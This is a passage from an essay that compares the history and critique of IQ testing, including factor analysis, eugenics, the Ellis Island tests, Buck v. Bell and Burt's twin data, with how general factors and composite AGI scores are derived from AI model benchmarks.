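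Carroll and Gould disagreed less about reification than their tone suggests. Carroll compared factors to abstractions such as gravity and mass, which are useful in describing physical events, and wrote that the idea that a factor is a cause "is only a hypothesis" until other evidence supports it. Gould had also written that the correlations don't show what causes them. Both accepted that factor analysis can't show whether g comes from genes or from schooling. Carroll denied that factor analysts in general had forgotten this, though he conceded that Spearman might have.

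Carroll also cautioned that a g calculated from mostly verbal tests is weighted towards verbal ability, so a good measure needs a suitable variety of tests. He noted that psychologists still disagreed about whether g was a single trait or a mixture of several.

Wendy Johnson and her colleagues found near-perfect agreement between the general factors of three test batteries. This is good evidence that the general factor, g, is a stable summary, but not that it is a cause. Two consumer price indexes with different baskets of goods will also rise and fall together, though neither causes prices to change.

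### Correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that positive correlations can arise without any general ability. In his theory, now known as sampling theory, each test draws on many small elements of the mind, and two tests correlate because they share some of these elements.

Suppose there are 100 elements that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 elements, half of what each uses, so they will correlate at about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would account for about 55% of the variation, which is typical of human results. Yet the ten tests probably have no element common to all of them.

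Sampling theory also predicts that different batteries will agree. Ten tests together use nearly all of the 100 elements, so total scores on two different ten-test batteries would correlate at about 0.91. The factors behind the totals leave out what is specific to each test, so they would correlate almost perfectly. Thomson would therefore have expected Johnson's result.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who reads well can learn arithmetic from a book, and a child who is good at arithmetic can follow a science lesson that adds to their vocabulary. Suppose talents for reading and arithmetic are unrelated across children, but every point of either ability adds 0.3 points to the other. The two abilities will then correlate at 0.55.

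Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, gives a special role to attention and working memory. Most tests require these as well as a more specific skill, and weak attention or working memory can cause failure even if the specific skill is excellent. Someone who keeps losing track of the steps will do badly on both arithmetic and pattern problems, however good they are with numbers and shapes.

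Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the correlations. The alternative theories accept psychometric g but explain the correlations without psychological g. A child's g score could be the same under mutualism and sampling theory, so choosing between them takes other evidence, such as how children's abilities develop or what happens when a school improves one of them. If mutualism is right, teaching a child to read well should eventually help with other subjects, whereas under sampling theory it would help only with subjects that use the same elements.

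Gould's charge of reification is therefore a fair objection to treating a large general factor as proof of a single underlying ability, but it is not a reason to stop calculating the factor.

### General factors among AI models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so the researchers removed the most similar ones and kept 591. They used 12 tests, most made from MMLU questions.

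All 66 correlations between the tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in the cited human studies.

The tests may partly explain the difference from people. Many had hundreds of questions, far more than a person could answer before getting tired, and longer tests give more consistent scores and higher correlations. None of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions from some tests when models with high scores on the rest of the test did no better on them. This is standard practice, but it tends to strengthen correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63, slightly above the usual 0.55 to 0.60 among Wechsler's verbal tests.

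The researchers had expected the tests to fall into four CHC categories (reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge), but the data did not fit them. Apart from the general factor, they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so a model's score on law and ethics almost exactly predicted its score on medicine. Few doctors know much international law, but a model trained on texts about one subject has usually been trained on texts about the other.

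This gives benchmark makers a reason to doubt that CHC's categories describe how models differ. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tests matched the categories poorly: two of the three reasoning tests were school mathematics. A scheme with ten abilities can still be a sensible checklist even if models' scores don't group into those ten abilities.

Ilić and Gignac left open whether models show intelligence or only achievement, meaning acquired skill, and called their factor "artificial general ability". Krakauer wrongly describes them as having concluded that models show only achievement. A general factor can't settle the question, because training on more text would by itself raise a model's scores on most tests.

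Other researchers have also found a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a fault of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation, but a standard statistical check allowed for up to three factors.

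### Why AI models are not a random sample

If a psychologist tested people aged 5 to 25 and ignored their ages, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary. Studies of AI models have a similar problem, because later models are better than early ones at nearly everything.

Krakauer tried to correct for release date. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks. These covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. He then predicted each model's score on each benchmark from the model's release date, and analysed only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The first component's share fell to 77%, which is still high.

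He also divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, on four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor rose while every company took the same approach, using larger models and more data, and fell when companies began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but the evidence for the fall is weak. When he shuffled the scores of seven models at random, which removes any real relationship, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With only four models, that figure would occur by chance more often. Krakauer calls the result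 for the last period descriptive.

His evidence for an earlier fall is a little better. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. But by 2024 the best models were getting nearly full marks on some of these tests. When scores bunch together at the top, correlations weaken even if the models are no more specialised than before.

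Model size also complicates a combined score, because larger models tend to do better on most tests and size is a design decision rather than an ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed models' results on 19 reasoning and language tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on it. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, two large factors replaced this one, accounting for 41% and 36%.

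But size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. Controlling for it reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the average for mental tests in people. Ilić and Gignac similarly found that size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their general factor.

Even models of the same size and date are not independent cases. Many are adapted versions of the same few originals, so a study of 591 models may resemble a study of 591 people from a few dozen families. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Companies also train with particular benchmarks in mind, and may release only the models that did well in their own tests. A different set of models could therefore produce a different general factor, so it is risky to generalise from one set to future models.

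A general factor also can't detect a weakness that every model shares, whatever the sample, because it describes how models differ from one another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study had scored zero, memory storage would not have affected the correlations, and the general factor could have accounted for 90% of the variation among the models even though none of them could remember a conversation from the day before. The pattern of correlations therefore can't show whether any model has the full range of abilities, although Krakauer suggests that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about that pattern.

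### Weighting GPT-5's ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues do not use a general factor to calculate their AGI score, but simply add up the points for the ten abilities. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 4 out of ten for working memory, 3 for speed and none for memory storage. Other ways of combining its ten scores therefore give very different results:

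| Method | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Ten equal weights | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double | 66% |
| Working memory, memory storage and speed count double | 49% |
| Leave out memory storage and speed | 67.5% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |

To calculate the geometric mean, one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

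Each of these methods is defensible. A company might leave out speed because it depends on the hardware, and memory storage because its product keeps notes in a separate database. A critic might count memory double because a worker who forgets everything overnight is not much use. Equal weights are simple and harder to adjust to favour a preferred system.

The method can also change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose one system scores 10 out of 10 on five abilities and 2 on the other five, while another scores 5.5 on all ten. The uneven system scores higher on the ordinary average, 60% to 55%, but lower on the geometric mean, 45% to 55%.

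A system with full marks for everything scores 100% under all these methods, whatever the weights, so the choice of method doesn't affect what Hendrycks and colleagues count as AGI unless someone leaves an ability out. It does affect statements about how far along a system is, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI.

### Penalising uneven abilities

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati objects to the ordinary average because strengths can make up for any weakness, however severe. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. He proposes a family of averages:

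score(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It is undefined when p is 0, so Fourati uses its limit there, the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. For two abilities scored 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

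GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% by this method, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58% rather than 57%.)

He supports the lower figures by comparing them with scores on other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, so an easier benchmark would have matched the ordinary average just as well.

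A score of zero is a more serious problem. A single zero would make the generalized mean zero whenever the exponent p was 0 or less, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, one millionth in his calculations. This is why his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% rather than 0%. The exact size of a number too small for any test to detect should not matter much, but it strongly affects this mean.

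Fourati's method gives GPT-5 about 23% when applied to the scores that add up to 57. If GPT-5 had scored 1% of full marks for memory storage instead of zero, the result would be about 36%, while the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 57.1%.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides the abilities. GPT-5 earned 70% of the points for reasoning, with full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within abilities, reasoning falls from 70% to 19% and hearing from 60% to almost nothing. The more subdivisions a list has, the more likely one of them is to score zero.

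Henry Molaison's case shows both the benefit and the danger of penalising a single severe weakness. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. Two years later he had an IQ of 112, which is above average. A geometric mean that included memory storage would have put him close to zero, an absurd score for a man who could hold a conversation and solve puzzles. But his IQ did not reflect how disabled he was, since he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

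### What institutions do with a single number

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the word commensuration for turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), they argue that this lets officials rank unlike things or trade one off against another, and makes whatever the number leaves out easier to ignore. It can also make a decision look impersonal, because the judgment took place earlier, when someone chose what to count.

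Florida once used IQ as a cutoff in death penalty cases. The US Supreme Court had banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, but Florida required a prisoner to show an IQ of 70 or below before a court would consider other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall's lowest admissible score was 71, so the rule excluded evidence of how he had coped at school and at work. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Florida by five votes to four, partly because the rule ignored the margin of error in IQ scores.

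A single number can also change what it measures. Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools after a magazine began to rank them. Students' test scores counted towards the ranking, so some schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores, which could raise a school's rank without improving its teaching.

AI benchmarks are also beginning to have official uses. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. Regulators may assess these capabilities with "indicators and benchmarks". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A high benchmark total would give a regulator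 only partly independent confirmation of that presumption, because Kearns's results suggest that the total partly measures model size, and larger models usually take more computing to train.

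## From scores to a ranking of people

An IQ compares a person's performance on certain tasks with a reference group's. Concluding that a low scorer is inferior by nature also requires assuming that the score reflects something inborn and that people with more of it are worth more. Several leading American testers assumed both in the early twentieth century.

### Goddard at Ellis Island

Henry Goddard, who directed research at a training school for the "feeble-minded" in Vineland, New Jersey, brought Binet's scale to the United States in 1908. Kathryn Paige Harden recounts in *Socially Valued, Not Inherently Valuable* (2021) that Goddard wrote in 1914 that the feeble-minded were "a more primitive form of humanity" who lacked either a sense of right and wrong or the power to control themselves. Harden, a psychologist who has overseen thousands of IQ tests, finds this abhorrent, but she also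 credits him with helping to draft the first law that required public schools to offer special education.

In 1913 Goddard's staff spent two and a half months testing immigrants at Ellis Island, mostly through interpreters. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) summarises the results. The staff chose 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians. In one group of 30 adults, 25 came out as feeble-minded and only three as normal. (The Survey calls them Russians, but the numbers fit the Jewish group, which included five children.)

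Goddard found this hard to believe, so he threw out every question that fewer than 75% of the immigrants had passed. More than 40% of the Jewish group still failed. He called the figure startling, but wrote that it is "never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity".

One of the discarded questions asked people to define common objects other than by their use. About 60% could not or did not do this, and said that a table was something to eat on and a horse was something to ride. Goddard found this shocking. The Kpelle farmers had also thought in terms of use. Goddard had probably measured schooling and mistaken a lack of it for a mental defect.

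Later writers have made the study look even worse. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, cites Kamin for the claim that 80% of Hungarians, 79% of Italians and 87% of Russians were feeble-minded, but omits that the samples were small and selected. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in a post for Econlib (2011) that Goddard expressly declined to estimate what percentage of immigrants in general were feeble-minded. Caplan overcorrects, though, when he says that Goddard deliberately studied a sub-normal group. Government doctors had already removed the people they recognised as mentally defective, and Goddard's staff then removed the obviously intelligent. Goddard regarded those who remained as average immigrants, and concluded that they were "of surprisingly low intelligence".

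The study helped persuade the doctors at Ellis Island. In 1913, deportations for feeble-mindedness were about 350% above the average of the previous five years, and in 1914 they were 570% above it. But according to GG Archives' *US Faces Great Eugenic Problem* (1917), officials turned away only 1,247 people as mentally defective in 1914, when about 1.2 million immigrants arrived. Two years after the tests, Goddard's school looked for fifty of the people it had studied. It found two and heard news of three more, and all five were apparently doing well. Goddard replied that so few cases could not contradict his standard, but nobody had any other evidence of how these immigrants coped with ordinary life.

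### Terman's brothers and Brigham's races

Terman's 1916 book describes two Portuguese brothers in California with IQs of 77 and 78. The elder was well liked and dependable, and Terman expected him to become an excellent labourer whom everyone would take for normal. But he insisted that "the tests have told the truth" and that no amount of schooling would make the boys capable citizens. He wrote that their level of intelligence was very common among Mexican, Native American and Black families, and that the dullness "seems to be racial". He wanted schools to put such children in separate classes, and he regretted that society could not yet be convinced that they should not have children.

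Terman had no proper figures for any of these groups, since his reference group largely excluded them. He could check the elder brother's score against the boy's success in work and friendship, but when the two conflicted, he trusted the score.

Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army tests, had much more data. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), he reanalysed the scores of about 81,000 American-born white recruits, 12,000 immigrants and 23,000 Black recruits. Immigrants who had lived in the country for more than fifteen years scored about as well as the American-born white recruits, and recent arrivals scored much lower. The obvious explanation is that immigrants learn English and get used to American ways, but Brigham concluded that each five-year wave had been less intelligent than the one before.

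Brigham then divided Europeans into three supposed races, Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean, a scheme he took largely from the eugenicist Madison Grant. No one had recorded which of these races the recruits belonged to, so Brigham, by his own account a novice in anthropology, estimated how much "blood" of each race a country had and divided its scores accordingly. The Nordics came top, and he wrote that their intellectual superiority "has been demonstrated".

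Brigham conceded that the tests measured education to some extent, and that more than half of the Black recruits from the South had not gone beyond the third grade. But he rejected comparisons between people with equal schooling. He believed that most people who had fallen behind in school or society had inferior heredity, and therefore that a Black and a white child with the same education were not typical of their races. Because he took disadvantage as a sign of inferiority, no evidence of disadvantage could count against his conclusion.

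He wanted Congress to select immigrants more strictly, and thought it even more important to stop "defective strains" in the existing population from having children. Yerkes, who had run the Army testing, wrote a foreword recommending the book to lawmakers and saying that it presented "not theories or opinions but facts".

Other scholars objected at once. Horace Mann Bond, director of education at Langston University in Oklahoma, reviewed the book in 1924. In a passage quoted in Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, he warned that such tests had in many cases become "funds for propaganda" and urged Black students to learn in detail how they worked. JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters* quotes the anthropologist Franz Boas attacking Brigham's claim that immigrants' hereditary quality had declined. Critics could also point to the Army's own figures, which showed that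 Black recruits from New York, Illinois and Ohio had higher median scores on the Alpha than white recruits from Mississippi, Arkansas and Kentucky. Few hereditarians wanted to conclude from this that white Mississippians were an inferior race.

In 1930 Brigham withdrew his conclusions. He had combined the Alpha, the Beta and individual tests into one scale, but now accepted that they did not measure the same thing. He also accepted that testers could not use tests in English to compare people with unequal chances to learn the language. He called his study one of the most pretentious of its kind and "without foundation".

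### *Buck v. Bell*

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, before Goddard brought Binet's scale to America. Intelligence tests therefore did not create the policy, but they made it easier to apply to people who seemed normal.

Carrie Buck was seventeen when her foster parents had her committed to a Virginia institution for "epileptics and feebleminded". She had recently become pregnant, and later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. Testers gave her a mental age of nine, and her mother, who lived in the same institution, a mental age of just under eight. Virginia needed a case to test its new sterilisation law, and its officials argued that the defect ran in the family. For the third generation, they cited Buck's baby, who was about seven months old. A social worker thought there was something not quite normal about the child's look, and a eugenics researcher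 judged her below average.

In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Surgeons sterilised Buck that October. Her daughter later made the honour roll at school and died of an illness at eight. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

The case against Buck relied on gossip about her family's morals as well as on mental ages. But the critics' second claim, that people used scores to put others at the bottom and keep them there, is hard to deny here. Binet had intended mental ages to describe a child's state on the day of the examination, and the state used them as evidence about children not yet born.

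### What the tests contributed to the 1924 Immigration Act

In 1924 Congress limited each European country's yearly immigration to 2% of the number of people from that country living in the United States in 1890, before most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000.

Kamin and Gould gave the testers much of the blame. Gould wrote that the Army data had their "most immediate and profound impact" on the immigration debate, and that speakers in Congress frequently invoked them. New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests* reproduces the passage. If he was right, intelligence testing helped shut out many of the Jews who later tried to escape the Nazis.

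Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein checked the legislative record in *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983). The Act does not mention intelligence tests. Test results came up briefly in committee hearings, where members mostly ignored or criticised them, and only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate. Congress did not call Terman, Yerkes, Goddard or Brigham to testify. Herrnstein was a prominent hereditarian and later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, so he had an interest in clearing the testers. But the historian Franz Samelson, who had no sympathy for hereditarians, had also doubted that the tests had much influence on the law.

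Congress had plenty of other reasons to restrict immigration. It had already passed a temporary quota law in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. *The Rise and Fall of the Immigration Act of 1924*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration, admits that the debate centred largely on "often ugly racial rationales". Senator David Reed, for example, made a case that did not depend on test scores. He argued that the newer immigrants had no training in self-government, and that future ones should be of the same races as the people already there.

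Critics of Snyderman and Herrnstein replied that ideas can reach politicians through newspapers and advisers without appearing in the debates. Harry Laughlin, the House immigration committee's expert on eugenics, had told the committee that southern and eastern Europeans were overrepresented in asylums and prisons. This kind of influence is real but very hard to measure, and much of Laughlin's evidence came from counts of inmates rather than from tests. Gould's claim that the debates "frequently" invoked the Army test data looks wrong, and the Act would probably have passed without the tests.

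The tests were therefore only a small part of the reason the law passed. Brigham and Yerkes still share responsibility for it, because they addressed law-makers directly and wanted restriction on racial grounds. The tests had more influence in schools and institutions than in Congress. Facing History's *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* quotes the psychologist Fred Kuhlman, who wrote in 1924 that the tests "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year".

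### Cyril Burt's twins

All of these claims assumed that IQ was largely inherited. The usual measure is heritability:

heritability = genetic variation ÷ total variation

If genetic differences account for half of the variation in a group's scores, the heritability is 0.5. This figure describes a particular population at a particular time and does not divide one person's IQ into genetic and environmental parts.

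Identical twins who grow up apart offer a simple way to estimate heritability. They share their genes, so if their homes are unrelated, the correlation between their IQs equals the heritability. Such twins are rare, and the British psychologist Cyril Burt reported more of them than anyone else. He published results for 21 pairs in 1955, for more than 30 in 1958 and for 53 in 1966. Kamin noticed that Burt reported the same correlation, 0.771, all three times.

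A correlation normally shifts a little as the sample grows. With these numbers, the chance that adding 32 pairs to the first 21 would leave it the same to three decimal places is well under 1%, and several of Burt's other correlations also stayed the same. Kamin concluded that the figures were "simply not worthy of our current scientific attention". In 1976 the journalist Oliver Gillie reported that he could find no trace of two women whom Burt had named as collaborators. Burt's biographer, Leslie Hearnshaw, started out as an admirer but concluded that Burt had invented data. Later defenders argued that Burt had been careless in old age rather than dishonest, and that the women may have existed. Burt's papers are gone, so nobody can check, but the data are useless either way.

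Kamin rejected the other twin studies too, and some of his objections were fair. Many of the "separated" twins had grown up with relatives in the same town, so their homes were not independent. But later research has contradicted him. In 1990 Thomas Bouchard and colleagues in Minnesota reported a correlation of about 0.7 for 48 pairs of identical twins reared apart, close to Burt's figure. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) compared identical with fraternal twins reared together, using combined data on 11,000 pairs, and estimated heritability at 41% in childhood, 55% in early adolescence and 66% in young adulthood.

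Adoption studies support the view that both heredity and upbringing affect IQ. Adopted children's IQs tend to resemble those of their biological parents, even if the children have never lived with them. But a good home also raises scores. Kenneth Kendler and colleagues (2015) compared 436 pairs of Swedish brothers in which one grew up with his biological parents and the other was adopted, usually into a better-educated family. The adopted brothers' IQs were 4.4 points higher on average.

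Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) examined the DNA of nearly 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with test scores. Predictions based on these results explained at most about 5% of the variation in scores in other samples, far below the twin estimates. Part of the difference arises because each genetic variant has a tiny effect, so such studies miss many of them. Some of the associations are not direct effects of a child's genes, since parents who pass on certain variants may also provide more books. When researchers compare siblings, who share their parents, the associations become weaker but do not disappear.

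### Why heritability within groups does not explain gaps between them

In 1969 Jensen argued that because IQ was highly heritable, the gap between Black and white Americans was probably partly genetic too. The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered in 1970 with a thought experiment. A gardener takes two handfuls of genetically varied maize seed from the same sack and grows one in a tray of rich solution and the other in a tray of solution that lacks nutrients. Conditions are uniform within each tray, so differences in height within a tray are entirely genetic and heritability is 100%. Yet the difference in average height between the trays is entirely due to the nutrients.

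Lewontin showed that high heritability within groups leaves the cause of a gap between them open, but he did not show that the IQ gap was environmental. Jensen replied that if IQ was 80% heritable, ordinary differences in environment were too small to explain the gap. On his assumption, environmental effects have a standard deviation of only about 6.7 IQ points (15 × √0.2). A 15-point gap would then require the average Black environment to be 2.2 standard deviations worse than the average white one, which is worse than almost any white child's environment.

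The Flynn effect undermines this reply. By the same arithmetic, the environment would have had to improve by more than three standard deviations in thirty years to produce the 21-point rise among Dutch conscripts, and genes cannot have caused that rise. William Dickens and Flynn suggested how IQ could be highly heritable and still respond strongly to the environment. A child with a slight genetic advantage in reading may get more books and better classes, so twin studies will count as genetic some benefits that come partly from the books. A change that gives everyone more books can still raise the whole population's scores.

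Dickens and Flynn also estimated that Black Americans gained between four and seven IQ points on white Americans from 1972 to 2002, though Jensen disputed the size of the gain. If Dickens and Flynn are right, a substantial part of the earlier gap was environmental, because genetic change could not have happened that fast. DNA studies do not provide good evidence for a genetic explanation, because most of them use people of European ancestry and their predictions become much less accurate in other populations. We can therefore learn little about the cause of a gap by comparing groups' average predictions.

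### Gould and Morton's skulls

Gould's best-known example of bias predates IQ tests. Samuel Morton, a Philadelphia doctor, collected about a thousand skulls in the early nineteenth century and measured their capacity, first by filling them with seed and later with lead shot. He ranked white people's skulls as the largest on average and Black people's as the smallest. Gould noticed that when Morton switched to shot, the average for the African skulls rose by 5.4 cubic inches, but the average for the Caucasian skulls rose by only 1.8. Seed can easily be packed loosely or tightly, and Gould suggested that Morton had unconsciously packed it to suit his expectations.

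Gould had not measured any skulls. Jason Lewis and colleagues measured about half of the collection and reported in *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011) that Morton's shot measurements were accurate and that his few errors did not favour white people. They also found mistakes in Gould's calculations, and concluded that Gould, not Morton, had let his expectations affect the numbers.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied in 2014 that Gould had also trusted the shot measurements. Gould's charge concerned the seed measurements, so remeasuring the skulls could not test it. Paul Wolff Mitchell later found Morton's handwritten seed measurements, which Gould had never seen, and reported in 2018 that they were imprecise but showed no clear racial bias. Gould's suspicion was reasonable given the averages he had, but probably wrong.

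Mitchell did not think this vindicated Morton. Friedrich Tiedemann, a German anatomist of the same period, got similar measurements, but he stressed how much the races overlapped and argued against slavery. Morton reported averages and treated them as a ranking. Morton's actual case is more useful to a critic of testing than Gould's version, because it shows that a researcher who measures honestly can still build a racial hierarchy on the results.

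### Intelligence and the right to rule

Stephen Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that the concept of intelligence has always been linked to power. Aristotle held that people with more reason were natural masters and people with less were natural slaves. For most of the Christian era, European rulers claimed their position by birth or divine right, and many people valued piety above cleverness. The argument that intelligence entitles people to rule returned when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones, and when colonial powers needed to justify governing other people's land.

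Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks this history still affects AI. His example is a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and others wrote that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that people in earlier centuries would have given as much credit to hard work and moral virtue. He also cites a study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, who found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields, including computer science, whose members think success requires brilliance. The finding is a correlation across disciplines, so it doesn't show that talk of brilliance keeps people out.

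Cave suggests that affluent white men worry most about superintelligent machines because they have most to lose if intelligence confers the right to rule. But someone can fear that a much more capable machine could take control without believing that it would deserve to. Cave puts forward most of these links as hypotheses. He takes no position on the science of general intelligence, says that its misuse does not discredit all psychometrics, and does not want people to stop using the word "intelligence". He also repeats the claim that Brigham's book contributed to the immigration laws, without mentioning that it is disputed.

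### From eugenics to AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a stronger claim in a 2024 paper. They trace much of the motivation for building AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", as *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, puts it. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements. The first is transhumanism, which advocates using technology to enhance people beyond present human limits, and the last is longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

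The argument's historical claim is that eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that people from the seven movements then promoted and paid for research on AGI. Globaia notes that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru says in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that she was surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics" when she read Goertzel, who wrote about creating beings that would surpass humanity. The argument also claims that the old attitudes survive. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the evidence for this in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*.

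Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that debates in Silicon Valley rest on shared assumptions, but objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI shares these views. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, who are also critics of AGI, stress how much definitions of AGI and the values behind them conflict.

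A more basic objection is that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is sound. Galton coined the word "eugenics" and helped invent the correlation coefficient, which Kamin used to expose Burt. Harden says that anyone who does statistics is indebted to Galton and his fellow eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft assessed GPT-4, took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics signed in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. The statement also gave average IQs for Black and white Americans, which is a reason to check what else came with the definition. But the definition itself mentions only reasoning, planning, solving problems, learning quickly and similar abilities, and a researcher can accept or reject it without any view about race.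 To show that eugenic values still shape AGI benchmarks, a critic would have to point to a choice of task, sample or weight that those values explain better than convenience does, but Gebru and Torres mostly study the leaders of the AGI movement rather than its tests.

### How a human-machine scale could rank people

A machine's score could lower the standing of the people it outscores. If others respect a person mainly for being clever, they may respect that person less when a cheap program is cleverer. The danger would be greatest while machines outperform only some people. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, so losing to one doesn't lower a weak player's standing relative to a grandmaster's. By contrast, a program that outperforms 60% of adults divides people into those who score above it and those who score below it.

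The evidence on how people react is thin and mixed. Armin Granulo and colleagues (2019) found that people would rather see a colleague replaced by another person than by a robot, but would rather be replaced by a robot themselves, partly because that threatened their self-worth less. In experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023), people who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human qualities as more essential to being human. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2020) found that thinking about robot workers made people less prejudiced against other human groups, apparently because it reminded them of what humans share.

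In *AI-induced dehumanization*, however, Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill reported that people who saw social and emotional abilities in a machine came to see other people as less human and were more willing to accept the mistreatment of workers. None of these studies tested what happens when someone learns that a machine scored higher than a particular group of people.

Employers can act on a comparison between workers and a model without any theory of human worth. If a company reads that a model matches experts in an occupation, it may cut pay or jobs there, even if the benchmark didn't cover the whole job. Cave worries that the public will be concerned about lawyers and other professionals, while poorer people bear more of the harm. Employers who made such cuts would be ranking workers by the cost of replacing them. Brigham's ranking also claimed that the people at the bottom were born inferior,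 which a comparison with a machine doesn't support.

The human data behind a benchmark could be misused more directly. The Army had recorded recruits' birthplaces along with their test scores, and Brigham used those records for his own purpose, to rank nationalities. To show that the human sample Burnell and colleagues ask for is representative, researchers would have to record which groups its members belong to. Someone else could then use those records to compare the groups on reasoning or attention, even if names were removed to protect individuals.

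Some people would want such a comparison. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* describes how advocates of scientific racism now call it "human biodiversity". The AGI benchmarks have so far given them little data they could use. Hendrycks and colleagues tested no people, and ARC Prize compared its players mainly by occupation and experience.

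## Whether the critique of IQ tests applies to tests of machines

The argument for applying the critique of IQ testing to AGI benchmarks has four premises:

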